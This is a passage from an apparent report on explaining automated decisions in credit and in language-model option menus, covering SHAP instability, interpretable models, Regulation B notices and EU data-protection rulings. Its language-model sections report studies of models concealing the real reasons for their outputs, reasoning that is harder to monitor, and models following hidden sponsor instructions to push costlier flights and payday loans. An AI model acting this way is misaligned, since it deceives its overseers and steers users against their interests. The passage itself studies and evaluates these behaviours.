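### Equally accurate models with different reasons

An explanation can correctly describe how one model works and still depend heavily on chance, because retraining on the same data might produce an equally accurate model that works differently. This often happens when two inputs contain nearly the same information, such as a customer's card balance and the share of her credit limit in use, since a model can rely on either one.

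*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The order of importance was unstable for 23% of pairs of inputs. For the worst pair, the order in one model predicted the order in another about as well as a coin toss.

Results on credit data can look much steadier. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) reports on 100 retrained models of credit card default. The customer's credit limit was the most important input in 96 of them and the second most important in the other four. Overall agreement between the rankings was 0.9775, where 1 is perfect, although inputs ranked in the middle changed position. But these rankings add up importance across all customers, so a bank with a very stable overall ranking could still give one refused customer different reasons after each retraining.

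Models with nearly the same accuracy may reach different decisions about the same person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measures this with *ambiguity*, the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one such model. In a dataset about rearrest, ambiguity was 44%. Switching to a single model with 1% less accuracy could change over 17% of predictions, according to the summary in *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020).

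The lender's model estimates the branch customer's risk of default on a loan at 9%, which is above the lender's 8% limit, so the filter removes the loan. Another model might estimate her risk at 7.5%, and the loan would then pass the filter and could appear on her screen. An accurate explanation of the 9% estimate would not tell her that the lender could just as reasonably have used the other model.

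The lender could have a person review such cases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that a system that declined to predict whenever rival models conflicted would decline at a rate equal to its ambiguity. At an ambiguity of 44%, the lender would have to review almost half of all cases by hand. It seems more practical to review only cases where the conflict adds or removes an option, and to record why the lender chose its model.

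Comparing two models' predictions for existing customers will not always reveal a difference between the models. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a study by Anders and colleagues in which two credit models made identical predictions for every person in the data. Gender influenced one, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. An auditor could tell them apart only by examining the models or testing them on altered records.

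### Models that people can read

These problems mostly disappear if the model is simple enough to read. A scorecard, long common in credit, gives points for each fact about a person and adds them up. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one that estimates the chance that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. Someone aged 18 to 24 gets one point, someone aged 40 or over loses one, and prior arrests add points. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, 0 means 26.9% and 1 means 50.0%.

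A 24-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, so her estimated risk is 50.0%. On her 25th birthday, it falls to 26.9%. Anyone can check that calculation and object that a birthday should not matter so much, whereas a similar jump inside a large neural network could easily go unnoticed.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models like this instead of black boxes with explanations attached. In her view, an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, users can't tell which 10% of its answers are wrong. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while relying on different factors. For example, ProPublica's simplified version of COMPAS used race, but Rudin says COMPAS itself may well have relied only on facts correlated with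 race, such as age and criminal history.

Her further objections are more practical:

- COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of forms will have at least one.
- A judge who can't see that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime may not realise that she needs to take it into account herself.
- A company that charges for each prediction loses its business if customers can do the calculation themselves, so it has a reason to keep the model opaque.

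Rudin also disputes that black boxes are usually more accurate when the data are meaningful facts in a table, as in most lending. On records from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. In her work predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained much more by understanding the results well enough to correct the data.

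Finding a good simple model takes work. One approach is to search for the model that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of complexity. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule earns its place only if it lowers the share of wrong answers by at least one percentage point, for example from 30% of training cases to 29%. Solving this can require a lot of computation and people who know the subject, which many organisations lack.

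Rudin proposes that regulators ban black-box models in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. She thinks the ban might cover credit scoring, but warns that applying it too broadly could discourage useful products. She also proposes a weaker rule, which would require anyone introducing a black-box model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

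### Replies to Rudin and the cost in accuracy

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against methods that build a simplified copy of a model. The Shapley calculation for loan A accounts exactly for the difference between the loan's score and the reference, and only for that difference, without building such a copy. An explanation can therefore be incomplete without being false, although the sampling problems that Hwang and colleagues found show that SHAP software often gives inaccurate explanations in practice.

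*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) notes that even readable models, such as lists of rules and decision trees, get harder to follow as they grow. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) says that a readable credit model can also produce patterns that contradict financial intuition once it includes interactions between inputs.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed, but it suggests that readable credit models are often somewhat less accurate than opaque ones. Studies usually measure accuracy by AUC, which in lending is the chance that a model rates a random borrower who defaults as riskier than a random borrower who repays. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues, which compared 41 methods on several credit datasets. Ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 percentage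 points of AUC. That benchmark predates some newer methods for building accurate readable models, so the gap may now be smaller.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a more recent comparison that does not specifically test lending, reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. Out of 10,000 pairs of cases, the black box would put about 170 more in the right order. The paper also turns explanations of the black box into predictors and finds that little accuracy is lost. It concludes that a black box with explanations performs well, which counts somewhat against Rudin's position. But explanations can predict similar outputs without giving the real reasons for them, and that was her main complaint.

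Both comparisons also use fixed datasets, so neither measures what a team might gain by using a readable model to find errors in the data. Rudin's grid example suggests that finding such errors can matter more than the choice of algorithm, though it is a single project outside finance.

A lower AUC does not translate directly into lost profit. If a lender making 10,000 loans switched to a readable model that let through 20 more defaults at $6,000 each, it would lose $120,000, or $12 a loan. That might be worth paying for reasons that customers and staff can check, or it might be too much if the lender makes only $15 on each loan. The lender's cutoff score also matters, because a model can be better on average but no better near the cutoff.

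On this evidence, Rudin's claim that there is often no significant difference is too optimistic as a general assumption about credit. Her weaker proposal still looks sensible, because a lender has to build and test a good readable model to find out how much accuracy it would lose by using one. The stronger proposal depends on how much accuracy society is willing to give up. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later restatement, would allow a black box only if nobody could find a readable model of "similar" accuracy, and it is debatable whether 0.900 is similar to 0.917.

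Some lenders could also compromise by keeping a readable model and adding a small complex one on top, or by using SHAP to find the most important inputs to a black box and then building a readable model from those. Neither approach would have shown the customer loan D, because the formula that ranked it fourth, acceptance times profit, was already easy to read.

### What supervisors think the tools can do

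The BIS paper by Pérez-Cruz and three colleagues, which presents their views and not those of the BIS, sets out how financial supervisors might handle these problems. They consider SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals useful but limited. They warn that explanations can misrepresent the model, change sharply after small changes in the data, fail to hold for a wider population, and mislead people while sounding plausible. There is also no agreed standard for checking whether an explanation is correct.

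They conclude that one method may not be enough for a complex model and that supervisors may need to require several. People who validate a model need to know how it behaves overall, while a customer needs to know what affected her own result. The tests above suggest that a bank using several methods should have to say in advance which one serves which purpose, because otherwise having several makes it easier to pick the most convenient answer.

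Banks often can't run these tests properly on models they buy. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from outside suppliers. When the BIS paper appeared, US and Japanese guidance let banks adapt their checks to the information available, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considered a bought model unfit for use if the bank did not fully understand it.

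Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would ask developers to justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones under a range of conditions, a requirement close to Rudin's weaker proposal. Unlike her, they suggest that supervisors could sometimes waive part of the normal standard of explanation. The complex model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly" better and fall only slightly short of the standard. The bank would also need safeguards such as repeated stability tests, closer human oversight and an automatic way to stop the model in extreme conditions.

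The paper doesn't specify how large an improvement would be enough. A supervisor applying the idea to a lender would have to set a minimum and decide whether to measure the improvement by defaults avoided, profit, or better loans for customers.

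## Explaining options written by a language model

The explanations in the previous section all started from a score, such as loan A's 270. A language model doesn't score the options it writes, so an official who asks it for four ways to shorten a hospital waiting list can't look up which option came fifth.

### Chances instead of a candidate set

The closest thing to a candidate set here is a set of chances. For a given prompt, model and settings, an option *x* has a probability

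p(x) = the combined probability of every reply that includes *x*, in any wording.

Nobody can add up all the possible replies, but p(x) can be estimated by running the model repeatedly, as in the replays described earlier, and counting how often option x appears. Suppose p is 0.96 for Saturday operations and 0.30 for moving minor operations to local clinics. Then almost every official who asks will see Saturday operations, but fewer than a third will see the option of using local clinics.

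The prompt acts as a loose filter. If the official adds "within this year's budget", the model may rarely suggest hiring surgeons, but it could still do so. Many products also search the web or a set of files and paste the passages they find into the prompt before the model starts writing. That search does have a candidate set, a score and a cut-off. If it pastes in ten passages and a report on the hospital's own successful trial ranks eleventh, an investigator can discover this the way she found loan D, but not by studying the language model. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) examines a later step, in which a model's preference for certain sources may lead it to pass over a provider that meets the user's request.

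Officials and consumers already use language models in this way. The Veterans Affairs contract list is one example from government. In policy research, Brunnermeier thanks the language model Claude Fable for comments on his August 2026 paper for central bankers, but does not specify which points it influenced. He also lists cheap, personalised financial advice among the benefits of AI. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026).

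### Asking the model for its reasons

The official could ask the model why an option is missing and get a fluent answer. Brunnermeier warns that this answer is another output of the model, not a record of what caused the first output, so someone has to test it.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, ran such a test on lists. They used three reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and 50 requests, such as naming the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, one item appeared in nearly every list, such as Einstein among the scientists. The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave that item out. Some sentences gave a plausible reason (pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted Einstein's name) and others an absurd one (hatred of humans). They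 generated 100 lists per request for each version, then asked the model why the item was missing.

| Model | Item still listed, absurd ground | Model disclosed the ground | Item still listed, plausible ground | Model disclosed the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without the inserted sentence, the item appeared in over 99% of lists. When the models didn't disclose the real reason, they gave plausible ones, such as that the list favoured scientists who did most of their work within the century.

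Some of the disclosure rates may be too low. There were 30,000 follow-up questions, the same as the number of altered runs, which suggests the researchers also asked about items the model had listed. Excluding those runs could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate of 35.3% to as much as 63%, but its rate of 5.1% to only about 7%.

Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises the longer history of experiments that plant a cue in the question itself. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that models followed biasing features of a prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, without mentioning them in their reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues gave models a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a cue pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to that answer, they attributed the switch to the cue and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's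 reasoning mentioned the cue in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and cues that always pointed to a wrong answer. Written cues changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those that contained one. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these runs, and the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that the model had previously given the same answer 35.5% of the time.

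Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less than someone who also sees the reasoning. By a rougher keyword count, the cue appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the final answer about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

The rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young suggests this is partly because his cues were more explicit and his criteria broader. Grading the same 10,276 replies a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young ran each question only once with each cue, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such tests should allow for variation between runs. Some of the switches may have been due to chance, in which case the model had no influence to report.

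OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra could control this reasoning better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. This finding came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring.

Putting a reason under every option can even make people more likely to accept a wrong one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people answers they could not check. Participants were more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards.

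### Changing one fact at a time

A more reliable approach is to change one fact and see whether the model's decision changes, rather than rely on the model's own explanation. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. For each fact tested, they wrote two versions of an application that differed only in that fact, then examined the pairs in which the model approved one version and rejected the other.

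If *b* pairs flip in favour of the fact and *c* against it, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

Suppose that in 1,000 pairs a model approves 60 applications only when the fact is present and 23 only when it is absent. The fact then raises approvals by 3.7 percentage points, and the statistic is 37² / 83, or about 16.5. A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. A researcher who tests 20 facts will get some false alarms, so she should divide the 5% by 20, which raises the threshold to about 9.1. Arcuschin and colleagues made a similar correction. They reported a fact as an unstated influence only if the model also cited it in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

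Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive obstacle in the first version and as outweighed by good credit in the second. Gemma 3 27B favoured applications written in a formal tone by 4.4 points and applicants with good English by 4.8 points.

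These effects are small, and the method can only find influences that someone thought to test. Rewriting one fact may accidentally change another, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed facts, mostly to avoid this. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the method detected 85% of the biases. To apply the method to written options, Arcuschin and colleagues suggest replacing "approved or rejected" with a count of how often something appears.

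### What a look inside the model adds

Researchers who can read a model's internal state can look for causes that the text omits. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks confirmed in 2025 that models' internal representations of demographic traits cause biases like the ones above.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool in July that they call the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in successive layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers, *h*. Using 1,000 varied prompts, the researchers measured how a small change in *h* affects what the model goes on to write, either immediately or later. They averaged the results into one matrix *J* per layer. For any new state, the lens then calculates

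word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where *norm* rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's own table for turning its final state into a score for every word or word fragment, and *softmax* turns those scores into probabilities. The highest entries are words that the model is disposed to say, including some that never appear in its reply.

In one model that developers had trained to please biased graders, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". While Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results, the lens showed that the model had identified them as an attempt to plant instructions. Researchers can also suppress one of these patterns and see whether the model's behaviour changes, so a lens reading is easier to test than a reason the model gives. If "sponsor" appeared in the lens while a model was describing a loan as the best value, an investigator could suppress that pattern and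 see whether the model kept the loan on the menu.

The lens mainly finds concepts that fit in a single word or fragment, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are noise. Much of what a model does also bypasses the patterns the lens reads. Anthropic says that Claude could still recall simple facts and write fluently with those patterns suppressed. A well-known brand might therefore get onto a menu through simple association and leave little trace in the lens's readings. An option that never came up during processing would leave no trace. The lens also requires access to the model's internals, so a department that rents a model over the internet generally can't use it.

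### Models that favour a position, a brand or a sponsor

Language models can steer people in two ways, by favouring some of the options they read and by promoting some of those they write about. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied the first. Three models shopped in a mock online store that displayed eight products in two rows of four, while the researchers randomised positions, prices, ratings and labels. Their estimates imply the following choices if all eight products were identical, when an unbiased shopper would pick each position 12.5% of the time:

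| Model | Most favoured position | Least favoured position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column: 37% | Bottom row, third column: 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column: 27% | Bottom row, first column: 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column: 20% | Bottom row, second column: 6% |

Telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference, and the position bias remained when the models received a plain data list instead of a web page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A test of position bias is therefore valid only for the version tested. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) adds that experiments on which product a model picks don't measure what a person gains or loses from the choice.

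*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that Claude, GPT and Gemini models chose familiar brands almost every time when products were otherwise identical, but this advantage disappeared once quality differed at all. Empty praise can still outweigh quality. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1 picking the better of two frying pans until someone added meaningless claims of popularity to the other. The model openly cited those claims as its reason, so its explanation faithfully revealed a bad choice.

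A visible "sponsored" label made the models in the mock store less likely to pick a product, but private instructions from the company running the service have the opposite effect. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 models acting as travel assistants that certain airlines were sponsors. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier and colleagues repeated this with ten open-weight models, which recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, with rates from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B.

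The researchers also tested financial advice by having the operator tell the model to promote payday lenders and a user describe being short of money. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any reply that named a lender or used a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would also count. They put this error below 2%, but they checked only 30 replies, too few to establish a rate that low.

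Asking for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation cut the choice of sponsored flights from 46.9% to 1.0%. This is an easy way to guard against a biased recommendation, but the model in that test was given both flights. If a model leaves out a loan, the borrower would not learn about it from a table comparing the other three.

People are easier to steer with words than with the order of their options. Salvi and colleagues randomly designated a fifth of the titles in an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book from it. They used five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between the models.

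| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

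The labels that regulators usually rely on did not significantly change what participants chose. Participants could then exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep theirs. Learning about the promotion afterwards lowered the share who kept their book by only about five percentage points. The experiment shows a large effect on what people chose, but not that they ended up with books they valued less. The same influence would be easier to count as harm with loans, where the sponsored option can cost hundreds of dollars more.

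### Drawing the same menu a hundred times

An analyst can learn a lot about a written menu without access to the model's internals. In this invented example, the official's prompt contains a briefing note, and the department's search tool has added a brochure from a private hospital. One of the model's four options is to send patients to that hospital. The model's stated reason is that, according to the briefing, the hospital has ten free operating slots a week.

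The analyst runs the same prompt 100 times, each in a new conversation, with the same model version and settings. She groups options that differ only in wording, using rules she wrote beforehand, and counts how many menus include each option. Then she makes one change at a time and repeats the 100 runs. Finally, she gives the original prompt to another company's model. Each column adds up to 400 because each of the 100 menus has four options.

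| Option | Original prompt | Briefing says no free slots | Brochure removed | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday operations | 96 | 95 | 97 | 91 |
| Private hospital | 88 | 84 | 39 | 52 |
| Hire surgeons | 71 | 73 | 82 | 85 |
| Text reminders | 64 | 66 | 76 | 38 |
| Pool the surgeons' waiting lists | 47 | 48 | 58 | 81 |
| Minor operations in clinics | 30 | 31 | 43 | 44 |
| Anything else | 4 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

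The private hospital appears in 88 of the 100 original menus, so the official did not see it by luck. Reversing the fact that the model gave as its reason lowers the count by only 4, to 84, which is less than the standard error of about 5. Removing the brochure lowers the count by 49, with a standard error of about 6. The official may not know that the brochure was in her prompt.

The free slots may still matter. As with the overlapping credit problems earlier, either cause might be enough to keep the option on the menu, so the analyst also makes both changes together, and the count falls to 8. The model responds to the free slots, but only when the brochure is absent, so an honest explanation to the official would have to mention both.

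The options offered depend a lot on which model the department bought. The second model proposes pooling the surgeons' lists in 81 menus, compared with 47 for the first. When the models agree, as they do on Saturday operations, their agreement is weak evidence that the option is good, because they probably learned from much of the same text.

Mistakes tend to happen in the counting, especially if the analyst has another language model do the grouping. In their first attempt at the flight experiment, Maier and colleagues measured a sponsored rate of 4.7%, while the original results implied about 65%. The model grading the replies had reached its length limit before giving a verdict, and the software recorded the missing verdicts as "unclear". Reading a few dozen menus by hand would catch such an error.

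The analyst still has to look for options that no menu contains. She compares her list with what other hospitals have done and asks the staff who manage the bookings. They suggest phoning patients to check whether they still need surgery, which appears in none of her 500 menus. She then runs the prompt 100 more times, asking for 20 options instead of four. If phoning patients appears in 60 of the new lists, the model was able to propose it, but the limit of four options had kept it out. If it never appears, somebody has to add it by hand, and the analyst should record that it came from the booking staff.

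## Giving reasons for options in lending and finance

A lender with good logs could tell the branch customer why loan D never appeared on her screen. It may not be legally required to, because most laws that require reasons apply when a lender refuses a request or offers worse terms, and this customer was not refused anything.

### The notice a refused borrower receives

When a US lender refuses credit or worsens its terms, it generally must give the borrower a notice of what it did, called an adverse action notice. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the detailed rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes under that act. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender must give notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must contain either the specific reasons or an offer to supply them. An applicant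 who gets only the offer has 60 days to ask for the reasons, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

The lender must give specific principal reasons. Suppose someone applies for loan E, which requires two years in the same job, and the lender refuses because she has been in hers for only 18 months. "Length of employment" would be an adequate reason, but "You did not reach our minimum score" or a reference to the lender's internal policy would not.

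The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal factor because it looks odd. If the age of an applicant's car lowered her score, the lender has to say so, even if she can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The applicant for loan E would learn that her time in the job was a problem, but not that two years would have been enough.

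When an application goes through several stages, the lender must give the reasons from the stage the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring model but a loan officer then refuses her, the lender must give the loan officer's reasons. The notice only has to cover the first stage she failed, so it need not mention that a later risk filter would also have rejected her for loan E.

When the refusal comes from a score, the lender must work out which factors mattered most. The commentary accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed, or with all applicants. In this invented example, an applicant scores 75 points and needed 112:

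| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 38 | 8 | 50 | 20 |
| Use of credit limit | 20 | 35 | 15 | 38 | 18 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 22 | 12 | 23 | 13 |
| Recent inquiries | 15 | 18 | 3 | 19 | 4 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name her use of credit and employment under the first method, but her payment history and use of credit under the second. Both answers are acceptable. The first seems more useful to her because she wants to know what kept her from qualifying, which is the reason Shanklin and colleagues gave. In this case, the lender could avoid the discrepancy by giving three reasons, since both methods produce the same three. The regulation doesn't set a number, but the bureau thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

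The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to one of these. A lender that uses SHAP on a complex model could have trouble showing this similarity, because such a model has no separate points for each factor to compare. Hwang and colleagues found that rerunning the software can change the leading factor, so the lender might also have to decide which run gave the principal reason.

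### What is left of the circulars on complex algorithms

In guidance issued as Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders they could not use a model so complex that they were unable to give specific and accurate reasons for an adverse decision. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them not to tick the nearest box on the official sample form when none of the boxes matched the real reason. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

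The bureau withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025). It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" because it was still reviewing the documents, and said that in the meantime it would not prioritise action against firms that departed from them.

Lenders would still be unwise to send vague notices, because the circulars interpreted duties that remain in the regulation and its commentary. A lender that can't identify the factors its model actually scored still can't write a valid notice. The warning about ticking boxes also has an older basis in the Federal Reserve's parallel version of the rule, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile. That version requires a lender that counts only references from banks to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

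Lenders and borrowers no longer have the bureau's view of how much detail a reason needs when it comes from unusual data. There may also be fewer cases to settle the point, because the bureau announced in the same notice that it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require. State attorneys general and other federal regulators keep their own powers, and borrowers can still sue.

### What changed in April 2026

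On April 22, 2026, the bureau published CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on July 21. The rule did not change the notice requirements, and the bureau's July examination manual, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), restates them. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) opposes the rule, but NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* also lists adverse action notices among the unchanged provisions.

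The rule removed the "effects test". Under that test, a lending practice that disproportionately hurt a protected group could be discriminatory, even unintentionally, unless the lender showed a legitimate business need that it couldn't meet as well in a less harmful way. Regulation B now covers only intentional discrimination. According to the National Law Review, this still includes neutral criteria that stand in for race or sex, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to help or hurt people on that basis.

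The IRS never used race to select tax returns for audit, but the target it chose produced a large racial gap in audits. A lender that ranked loans by profit could similarly, without intending to, push the cheapest loans off the screen more often for one group than for another. Under the amended regulation, a borrower who proved this pattern would still have to prove intent.

The bureau argues that the act contains no wording about effects and that the old test rested on legislative history. But that history includes a 1976 Senate report, quoted by the bureau itself, which said courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices. NCLC adds that regulators and courts had accepted the test for about 50 years. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for this act, and the National Fair Housing Alliance is asking a federal court in Washington to strike the rule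 down. Borrowers can still bring claims about effects under the Fair Housing Act if the loan involves a home, and under some state laws.

The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The ban now covers only statements, including images, that a lender directs at applicants or prospective applicants. It used to cover practices too, such as where a lender advertised. Encouraging one group to apply also no longer counts as discouraging people outside the intended audience, so a lender could advertise its cheapest card to a chosen audience without breaking this provision. NCLC predicts that lenders will steer more people in protected groups towards expensive products. It may be right, but the rule is too new for anyone to have measured this.

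The third change, to special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, mostly concerns who may join and has little to do with explaining a menu.

### Why a menu can avoid the notice

The branch customer's case depends on what counts as an application. A bank employee who describes the loans on offer is answering an inquiry, so the bank owes no notice. Whether an inquiry becomes an application depends on the lender's response rather than the consumer's question. According to CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, it becomes one if the lender evaluates the consumer's information, decides to decline her and tells her so.

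A menu counts as a positive response. The commentary on notices gives the example of a lender that evaluates specific information about a consumer and tells her the amounts, rates and terms she could qualify for under various loan programmes. The lender may treat this exchange as an inquiry if it also explains how to apply. So the lender did not have to give the customer reasons for leaving loan D off the screen without comment, though it probably would have had to if the adviser had told her she could not have it.

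Other common ways of producing a menu have similar results:

| What happens | Does she get reasons? |
|---|---|
| She applies for loan D and the lender refuses | Yes |
| She asks about loans and sees only A, B and C | No |
| She applies for D, the lender offers C instead, and she takes C | No |
| She applies for D, the lender offers C instead, and she doesn't take it | Yes, within 90 days of the offer |
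| A broker sends her application to five lenders, four refuse, and she accepts the fifth's offer | No |
| A comparison site omits a lender from its list | No |

In the third row, the CFPB's definition of adverse action excludes a refusal that comes with a counteroffer if the applicant accepts it. A customer who accepts a worse loan because she needs the money therefore gives up her right to learn why the lender refused the better one. Such customers probably need the explanation most, because they have little power to reject a bad menu, like the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model whose fallback was poor.

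The rule for brokers can also keep a borrower from learning why lenders refused her. Suppose a broker sends her application to five lenders. Four refuse her because a credit bureau confused her with someone else, and the fifth charges her more for the same reason. If she accepts or uses the fifth lender's credit, Regulation B doesn't require the other four to tell her why they refused. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's examination manual excuses the other lenders if one approves the application, even if she doesn't accept or use the credit. Lenders should follow the regulation where the two differ.

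Comparison sites usually fall outside the duty too. A firm that only refers people to lenders, or selects lenders for them, counts as a creditor under the rules against discrimination and discouragement, but not under the rule on notices. The notice rule does apply if the site regularly takes part in the credit decision, for instance by setting terms.

These exceptions have a sensible purpose. The bureau wants lenders to tell people about loan terms before they apply, and a lender that had to send a formal notice for every product it didn't mention might tell them less. A narrower duty could avoid that problem, such as having to answer when a customer names a cheaper loan she qualified for, but Regulation B contains no such duty.

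### Who must explain a score in the European Union

European law regulates these decisions through rules on the use of personal data rather than rules on credit applications. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 15, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

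In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) on who must answer to a rejected loan applicant. A lender had refused a loan to the applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay. When OQ asked SCHUFA to explain, it disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the decisions were made by lenders.

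The Court saw that this argument would leave nobody to give an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, claimed to have made no decision. The Court therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low.

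This partly solves the problem of divided conduct, in which each firm can truthfully say that the other played a part in the decision. If a company estimates the branch customer's default risk at 9% and sends that figure to a lender whose filter automatically removes every loan above 8%, the company could be making the decision. A vendor that only sells software for the lender to run on its own data is in a different position, because the lender itself processes the customer's data.

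### What the explanation has to contain

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a customer, CK, who was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court and lost, but CK had to go to court again because the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling.

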